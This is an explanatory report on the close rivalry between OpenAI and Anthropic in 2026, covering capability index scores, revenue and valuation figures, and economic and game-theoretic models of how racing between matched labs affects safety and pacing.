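# Competition between two closely matched AI labs: its effect on pace, safety signals and outside oversight

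## The two leading labs and how close they are

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build and sell large AI models. In late November 2026 their newest models share first place on a leading index of general capability, with Google close behind. Both companies accept that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and they compete directly to sell it. When either one considers slowing down, testing for longer or letting inspectors in, it has to think about what the other will do in the meantime. Being so closely matched therefore affects how fast they build and release models, what they do to show that they are careful, and how far outsiders can check them.

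A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A *duopoly* is a market led by two firms, each of which must take the other's response into account. A lab's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, measured in weeks or months rather than test scores. *Racing* means developing as fast as a lab can, whatever the state of its safety work. *Pacing* means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and a *pause* is the extreme case.

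### From one company to two

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei thought that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was moving too quickly to commercialise the technology, according to a New York Times article that DT Next ran as *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. Murgia's Financial Times commentary, *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes a belief that AI needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI. These explanations come largely from the founders themselves. Anthropic has presented itself as the custodian of safe AI since its founding.

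For several years OpenAI and Anthropic sold mainly to different customers. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and built it into a mass consumer product; by March 2026 it claimed more than 900 million users and 9 million paying businesses. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, a few months after ChatGPT and concentrated on companies. That division has mostly disappeared. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in June 2026 traces the change to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software, and OpenAI responded by moving resources into its own coding product, Codex. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now says that business customers bring in most of the company's revenue, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking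 from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the two companies' top models at the same price, $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $40 per million output tokens.

### Level on capability, but only recently

The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI computes it by combining many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model. Epoch fixes the scale with two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the top score has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

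In early September 2026, Epoch's index scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) describes a later edition that puts each a point lower. The two-point gap is nominally a lead of seven or eight weeks, but it is within the error, since Epoch's 90% intervals for models near the top reach roughly three points either side of the score. By 26 November the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both stood at about 174, according to the newsletter tally *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), an Epoch report, also puts these two at the top. The rise from 166 to 174 deserves some caution because Epoch changed the index's statistical method in 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains,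 and scores are safer to compare within one edition than across two.

The totals are equal, but the models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's separate scale for mathematics. It scored 164 on the scale for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Which lab is ahead therefore depends on whether a customer wants a theorem proved or code written.

First place also changes hands often, though less often between companies than the usual figure suggests. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes in the leading model from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch's list of record-holders shows that only nine of those changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, a new OpenAI model replaced an older one. OpenAI held first place without a break from December 2025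 to June 2026. Just before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June, its best public model was four points behind OpenAI's, or about three and a half months. Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead since mid-2024, as ProPakistani noted. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between labs by the time the top score reached 174. On this measure, the two labs have thus been nearly equal for about half a year.

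All of these scores describe models that outsiders can test, but labs also have unreleased models, which may matter more for a race. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release, while the public index showed OpenAI well ahead. In November OpenAI published results for an unreleased internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does. Parekh points out that each lab takes that measurement on its own data, so nobody can use it to compare companies. Outsiders can therefore only guess how close the labs are, even though the tied scores of 174 show that their products are level.

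### Revenue, valuation and computing power

The financial figures vary a good deal in quality. Anthropic's come from the company itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) summarises the filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that contains some of them. Anthropic is legally liable for what it states in that filing. But American rules require an audit only of annual accounts, not of a single quarter or a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), so its autumn figures are best read as company-stated. OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts. The figure for its quarterly revenue comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The figure for its margin comes from investor documents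 that the Wall Street Journal viewed, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (company-stated) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Adjusted operating margin, same quarter | +15% (company-stated, via iXBT) | −109% (investor documents seen by the press) |
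| Annual run rate | $81 billion at 31 October (SEC filing) | about $50 billion in September (company to investors, via iXBT) |
| Valuation | about $1.2 trillion on traded shares, a week after listing (Parekh) | $1.25 trillion (private funding round, not yet complete) |
| Purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion (SEC filing) | about $750 billion (Parekh) |

Anthropic's reported revenue is $7 billion higher than OpenAI's, partly because the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay, including sales through Amazon and Google, before giving those partners their share. OpenAI counts what remains after it has paid its partner, Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it is the principal in these sales and follows established practice.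 Nobody has published the figures that would show how much of the difference comes from accounting.

Anthropic's lead in sales is also new. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports sales of $5.7 billion for OpenAI in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and $33.24 billion for Anthropic over the first nine months. Anthropic's growth rates imply sales of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so it passed OpenAI in the spring. Both companies' sales grew by nearly half in the third quarter. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the two companies' combined run rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

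Parekh's figure for OpenAI's run rate, heading towards $70 billion, is hard to reconcile with quarterly revenue of $10 billion unless it is a forecast. Asianet Newsable put Anthropic's market value at $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, 50% higher than Parekh's figure a week later, probably because the two count different sets of shares. On either count, both companies are worth more than $1 trillion. Computing commitments are promises to buy over many years, so they indicate what each lab plans but are a poor measure of the machines it can use today. Anthropic expects to incur about half of its total by the end of 2030.

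### Does "duopoly" fit?

The definition above requires that two firms lead the market and that each take the other into account. There is good evidence for the second condition. According to the Reuters report, Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, and OpenAI turned to coding tools a year later in response to Anthropic. Executives at both companies pressed their advisers for news of the other's plans to go public. Both companies also watch other competitors. For example, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the ECI record in November 2025, OpenAI took it back 23 days later.

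Whether only two firms lead depends on the measure. On top capability, the case for two leaders is strongest on the hardest tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for the best model from any other lab, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Safety filters blocked some tasks and lowered the top two models' scores, so their true lead over other labs' models may be wider.

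Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to lead in business spending, with Anthropic first, though a comparable figure for Google is hard to find because it sells its Gemini models inside a much larger company. OpenAI has a far larger consumer business than Anthropic, and its natural challenger there is Google, which can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine or its phones. On Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote, Google held the first three places in the week to 22 November, IT之家 reports. Meta came fourth and Anthropic fifth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Those votes record which answers people like to read, so they are a poor guide to which lab could automate research first.

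Google's recent progress makes it more than a distant third. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Gemini 4 Argon followed at 50. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place within weeks, until Fable 5.2 passed it with 65. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) then placed Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, third at 61. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59 against 58 for the best Claude models, at roughly half the cost per task or less. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver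 momentum ahead of IPO*. Kan and colleagues, whose firm predicted earlier in the year that Google's AI effort would decline, now write that they were wrong, but they still place Google clearly behind on frontier work.

The best common measure for the other labs is Epoch's table of 1 September, which predates GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 series. Each lag below is the gap between the lab's score and the top score, divided by the trend of 14 points a year.

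| Lab | Best public model | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | under 1 month |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4–5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4–5 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | about 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5–6 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | about 6 months |
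| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | about 6 months |

Each score has an error of two or three points, so the order among the followers means little. The lags of the Chinese labs may also be underestimated. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rested on private tests or held-back answers, and the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. Labs cannot train on questions they have never seen, so some of the followers' earlier scores may have been partly due to familiarity with the questions.

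DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same index. He argues that if the top model's lead over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI models are becoming a commodity and no small group of winners will take the market. The percentages are unreliable, since the ECI has no natural zero and a different choice of anchors would change them. The economic argument is stronger, because a cheap model half a year behind will often do for routine work. It applies less to the dangerous capabilities that safety policy is about, because those appear first in the strongest models.

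Two firms lead in the most capable public models and in the revenue from selling them, and they watch each other closely enough that they can fairly be called a duopoly. A strong third firm is close behind, and at least five more labs are within about half a year of the leaders. That limits what the two could achieve alone. If both had paused for six months from September while everyone else kept to the trend, most of the labs in the table would have caught up, although followers might well move more slowly without a leader to copy.

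The two labs' actions under this pressure are at least partly documented. The same four questions apply to each case from 2022 to November 2026: what the lab did, what it lost as a result, what its rival did next, and what an outsider could verify.

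## Why closely matched rivals race

A lab that delays a model for extra safety work gives its rival time to catch up. A month's delay hardly matters to a lab with a year's lead, but it can put a lab with a two-week lead in second place. Economists and game theorists have built formal models of this trade-off, and a few researchers have tested them in experiments with people. These formal models leave out most of what a real lab has to consider, but they show which assumptions lead to a race and how much each one matters.

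### A game for two companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two companies race to develop a technology. The game derives from a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster. In each round, both companies choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. Each company also earns 1.0 points in that round if both choose safe development, or 2.0 if both choose unsafe development. If only one chooses unsafe development, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

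The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average and neither company knows when it will end. The company ahead at the end wins a 100-point prize, and companies that tie share it.

In any single round, a company earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does: 2.4 rather than 1.0 if the rival plays safe, and 2.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival plays unsafe. At the end, a company that finishes first or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind keeps its round payoffs and faces no setback.

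The table gives the expected total for a company that follows one plan for the whole race. For example, if two companies are both unsafe throughout, each earns 18 points over nine rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 68. With a maximum risk of 60%, each has a 40% chance of keeping those points, so its expected total is 27.2.

| Own plan | Rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
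|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe plan is better whether the rival is safe or unsafe. At 60% and 90%, a company does best by matching its rival's plan, though at 90% being unsafe against an unsafe rival is only slightly better than staying safe (6.8 points versus 5.4). Two companies at 90% can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to, and get 6.8 points each instead of the 59 they would each get if both stayed safe.

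Mutual safety is also less stable than the table suggests, because a company need not be unsafe all the time. If it plays unsafe in one round out of nine against a rival that is always safe, it finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and earns 110.4 points. Its setback risk is only 10% even at the highest setting, so it can expect about 99 points instead of 59. When two companies are level, a very small cut in safety is enough to win the race. The rival's response in later rounds is the main thing that could deter such a cut, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines that response.

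### How people and language models played it

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play this game in pairs. They recruited the players online, mostly from South Africa and Poland. The maximum risk was 10% for 98 players, 60% for 105 and 90% for 138. After each round, players saw what their rival had done, how far each of them had got and how much risk each had built up.

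The players chose unsafe development in about 56% of the first five rounds, and they did so often even at the highest risk. The preregistered comparison between 60% and 90% risk showed no difference. The players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played. Unsafe play seems to have been somewhat more common at 10% risk than at the two higher levels. The paper's regression and fitted model both suggest this, although one of its figure captions says the opposite.

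The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. When the two were about level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe as if it had been safe. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. The effect of the rival's last move also shrinks by about half and becomes borderline significant in a further analysis that allows each pair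 its own starting tendency. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their registered tests had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause. Every treatment included a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition itself.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared the players with a simulated population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. At 10% risk, the most common strategy in the simulation is to always play unsafe. At 60% it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% to start safe and then copy the rival. With standard settings, the simulation predicts unsafe play in 99%, 98% and 2% of choices at these three risk levels. People's choices changed much less sharply, and the simulation matches them only when the researchers add so much noise that payoffs barely affect the choices. The experiment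 is therefore decent evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it gives only weak support to the theory's assumptions about how they calculate.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play against copies of themselves, and the results varied widely. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. A sentence in the prompt describing the company's head as a risk-taker, instead of as cautious, raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

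These results are a poor guide to what an AI system would advise a lab to do, because the models may not have understood the game. When the researchers tested an older model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

### Racing to the precipice

The game offers only two options, and the risk falls on the company that takes it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which safety is a matter of degree and a disaster hurts everyone. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build a powerful AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds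 the AI first. The probability that this AI causes a disaster depends only on the winner's safety level and equals 1 − *s*.

A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's safe win as much as its own when *e* = 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* = 1.

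Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by going below 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer that to the 0.25 it gets from losing. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60% probability of disaster.

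In general, with a capability gap Δ, the follower gains by overtaking whenever *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The probability of disaster in this best case depends on the gap and the enmity as follows.

| Capability gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
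| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Teams that are exactly level take no precautions unless enmity is zero. Outcomes less safe than those in the table can also be stable. In the example with a gap of 0.2, if the follower drops every precaution, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 80%. So a lab that thinks of itself as careful can take large risks because its nearest rival is careless.

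*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams can increase the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill. One reason is that with more teams, the two best are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the best-case risk averages 42% with two teams and 67% with five. If capabilities are spread over a range four times as wide, so that skill matters more than caution, the risk with two teams falls to 12%.

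In the paper's model, knowing more about the rivals' capability makes a disaster more likely. If the same two teams, with enmity of 0.5, don't know any capability, including their own, each chooses full safety and the risk falls from 42% to zero. A small cut in safety would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and it would make the win less valuable. When the teams know they are nearly level, the same cut wins the race for certain. Public benchmarks let OpenAI and Anthropic see how close they are within days of each release, which according to the model increases the pressure on both to cut safety, though unreleased models restore some uncertainty. The result applies only to information about capability, so it isn't a reason to avoid telling outsiders about safety work.

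In this model the worst outcome is a payoff of zero, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a catastrophic loss would not stop companies from racing. If the catastrophe would hurt a company equally whether it or its rival went first, the loss doesn't affect the company's choice, however large it is, and only the advantage of being first matters. This argument depends on the company believing that its rival will certainly go ahead and that the technology is no safer in one company's hands than in the other's. If the company's own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely, the size of the loss matters again.

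Armstrong and colleagues also make the strong assumptions that each team chooses once and cannot react to the other, and that any added safety slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving everyone a payoff of zero after a disaster assumes the disaster hurts all the firms equally. The percentages above follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts. But in real labs too, how cautious a leader can be seems likely to depend on the size of its lead relative to how much it minds losing.

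### How hard level and unequal rivals try

Economists studied research races long before anyone applied their work to AI. They mostly studied how much firms would spend on research, and left safety out. Two papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers set out the basic results, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and other recent work on AI races still cite them. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two firms advance towards a finishing line, and once one of them is far enough ahead, the other gives up. The leader can then finish at its own pace. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress depends partly on luck, so the follower always has some chance of winning. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes.

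Closely matched rivals race because the next step forward is worth most when they are level. If two firms each need three more breakthroughs to win, and each breakthrough is equally likely to go to either, the firm that makes the next one raises its chance of winning from 50% to 69%, while its rival's chance falls to 31%. Making the next breakthrough rather than losing it to the rival is therefore worth about 38 percentage points. If one firm needed one more breakthrough and the other needed four, it would be worth only about 13 points to either.

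AI development has no obvious finishing line, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) fits this better than models in which the race ends. In it, a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can overtake. Firms that are level compete on price and earn little, so each has a strong reason to innovate and pull ahead. Fiercer competition strengthens that reason, but it gives a firm that is behind less reason to innovate, because it lowers the profit from catching up.

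Aghion and co-authors looked for both effects in British industry in a 2005 paper. Patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further, a pattern economists call the inverted U. They argue that moderate competition spurs evenly matched firms to innovate, while very strong competition discourages so many lagging firms that most industries end up with one firm ahead.

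OpenAI and Anthropic have tied scores and matching prices, so they closely fit the description of level firms. Epoch AI's capability index gives only a rough check on the theory. In the first months after Anthropic drew level, the top score rose at about the same rate as it had while OpenAI was clearly ahead. In the autumn of 2026 it rose more than twice as fast. This faster rise is consistent with the theory, but Google was also releasing models quickly at the time, and the change in Epoch's method makes the comparison less certain.

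More effort also does not have to mean less safety. A firm that spends more on research could spend more on safety too, and Harris, Vickers and Aghion give no reason why it would not. The danger comes when safety work takes time that more spending cannot shorten, such as weeks of testing on a finished model. A lab then has to choose between being careful and being first, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

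### Microprocessors and proteins

Other industries offer evidence on both steps of the argument, from rivalry to speed and from speed to lower quality.

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon studied another market with two leading firms, Intel and AMD, which made nearly all the processors for personal computers. They estimated how the two companies set prices and research spending and how buyers decided when to upgrade, then simulated the market without AMD. In the simulation, product quality improved 4.2% faster, but buyers were worse off by about $12 billion a year because Intel charged more.

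That result conflicts with the idea that a close rival always speeds up innovation. A processor lasts for years, so a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold, which people will replace only if the new ones are much better. A monopolist can also charge higher prices, which make each improvement more profitable. A lab that rents out access to its models can withdraw an old model whenever it likes, and its customers keep nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have much less need than Intel to outdo their own old products, but higher prices would still make their improvements more profitable. Without its rival, either lab could charge more and would have more to spend, so removing one from the market would not necessarily slow the other.

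There is better evidence that haste lowers quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examined structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records objective measures of how well each structure fits the underlying data, which makes the field unusually well suited to this question. Scientists get most credit for being first, and the most promising proteins attract the most teams. Hill and Stein found that teams completed the structures of these proteins faster but at lower quality.

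Important proteins might simply be harder to study, which would also lower quality. To separate the two explanations, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker for them, as expected if racing is the cause. Biologists who work carefully but slowly lose credit, much as a lab that takes longer to build a careful model loses customers. The comparison with AI labs is only partial, because a poor protein structure can be improved later, and other scientists can see how good it is.

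A related study, Hill and Stein's *Scooped!*, estimated how much the losers of these races lost. When two teams worked on the same protein, the later team still received about 45% of the citations. The biologists they surveyed expected larger losses from being beaten than the study found. If lab executives overestimate the losses from coming second in the same way, they will race harder than their own interests require. The two-company game assumes that the loser gets none of the prize, which makes unsafe play much more attractive.

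### Whether buyers reward safety

Customers care about safety, so it can earn a lab money as well as cost it money. A public chatbot's mistakes hurt the company that deploys it. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. If enough buyers think this way, competition could make labs more careful.

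*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works through this argument in a model with one AI lab and several competing customers, such as travel agencies. The lab decides how much safety training to give its model and then bargains with each customer over the fee. Each customer can add its own safety training before competing for sales. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The customers bear the cost of accidents, and the lab benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

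Competition among the customer firms gives them one reason to invest more in safety. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would be best for all of them together. Under Tsoy's formulas, when there are two such firms selling nearly identical products, a given fall in costs is worth twice as much to each of them as it would be if they acted as a single company.

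Competition also reduces profits, so firms gain less from preventing accidents. For two firms, the incentive to invest in prevention falls as their products become more alike, until they are about two-thirds of the way to being identical. It then rises, but for nearly identical products it is still about 11% lower than for two firms in separate markets. Adding more firms also reduces how much each one invests.

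The lab may invest too little in safety training because it pays the full cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Its incentive to invest grows with the number of customers, since one round of training helps them all. With enough customers, the lab does all the safety work and they do none of their own.

None of this shows that rivalry between labs makes them safer. Tsoy sketches a version with several labs and concludes that they would charge lower fees and invest the same amount in safety. But that version assumes that each lab is matched with its customers before it chooses how much to invest, so buyers cannot reward a careful lab by choosing it. Whether buyers would do this in practice depends on whether they can tell which model is safer before they sign a contract.

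Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only everyday errors, such as bad advice or abusive language. Buyers notice those errors and lose money from them. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall mostly on other people, such as an AI helping someone attack a power grid. In the model, fines for accidents increase safety investment because they turn harm to others into a cost for the buyer. Moving existing liability from the buyers to the lab changes nothing, because the lab adds it to the fee.

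## When two rivals can hold each other back

A lab that cuts safety to get ahead gains less if its rival notices and speeds up too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 working paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies this reaction, which *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. The paper examines when two firms that care only about profit will keep to a safe pace without a government or contract forcing them to.

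### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so if time is in years, one unit of capability is what a firm adds in a year at full speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

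There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard, which is the probability per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

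Until a disaster occurs, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A<sub>i</sub>* − β*A<sub>j</sub>*), where *A<sub>i</sub>* is its own capability and *A<sub>j</sub>* is its rival's. Its profit rises with its own capability at a proportional rate α and falls with its rival's at a proportional rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed α − β.

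The paper compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level advance to the safety threshold and then move with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they both pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that has fallen behind races until it draws level, while the leader chooses its best response to a racing follower, which may be to slow down and let the follower catch up.

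A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh require this to hold from every possible position, including those where one firm has a lead.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

A firm that paces instead of racing gives up 1 − *g* units of capability a year. If it does this alone, its profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. If both firms do it, each also avoids the losses that its rival's extra progress would have caused, so the slowdown in profit growth is only (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two amounts are the exact cutoffs in the paper's main theorem.

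| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, the paper replaces it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

For example, suppose that α is 0.4, β is 0.2, *r* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, and that the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both pace forever, profits grow by 0.1 a year and the firms discount them by 0.3, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times a year's starting profit. If both race forever, profits grow by 0.2 a year but the hazard may end them, so racing is worth 1/(0.1 + hazard) times that profit. Joint pacing is therefore worth more when the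 hazard exceeds 0.1, which is also the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff is 0.2.

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by racing while its rival keeps pacing. The comparison above can't show this, because it covers only outcomes in which both firms do the same thing. The table below gives a firm's payoffs when each firm sticks to one plan forever, whatever its rival does.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
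|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

At a hazard of 0.15, each firm gets 5 if both pace and 4 if both race, so both would rather pace together. But a firm that races while its rival paces gets 6.7, and racing is also better if the rival races. Two firms that cannot react to each other will therefore both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

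Under the pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind immediately goes to full speed. A firm that breaks away therefore gets the joint-racing payoff of 4 rather than 6.7, so it does better to keep pacing and get 5. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.1, the same point at which it starts to give a higher payoff than racing, but only because the rival reacts immediately. If the rival never reacted, pacing would be an equilibrium only from 0.2 upwards.

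The paper also covers a harsher arrangement, in which both firms pace until either one departs from the agreed path, after which both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this arrangement works under the same condition as the pacing strategy, and for a wider range of profit formulas. The pacing strategy is more forgiving because the firm that was left behind catches up and both can then pace again. That would matter to real labs, which might exceed an agreed speed by mistake.

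*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the common description of AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, though it accepts that description for nuclear arms races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when hazards are intermediate, firms that cannot respond to each other do face a prisoner's dilemma, but firms that can respond face a coordination problem, because each wants to hold back if the other will.

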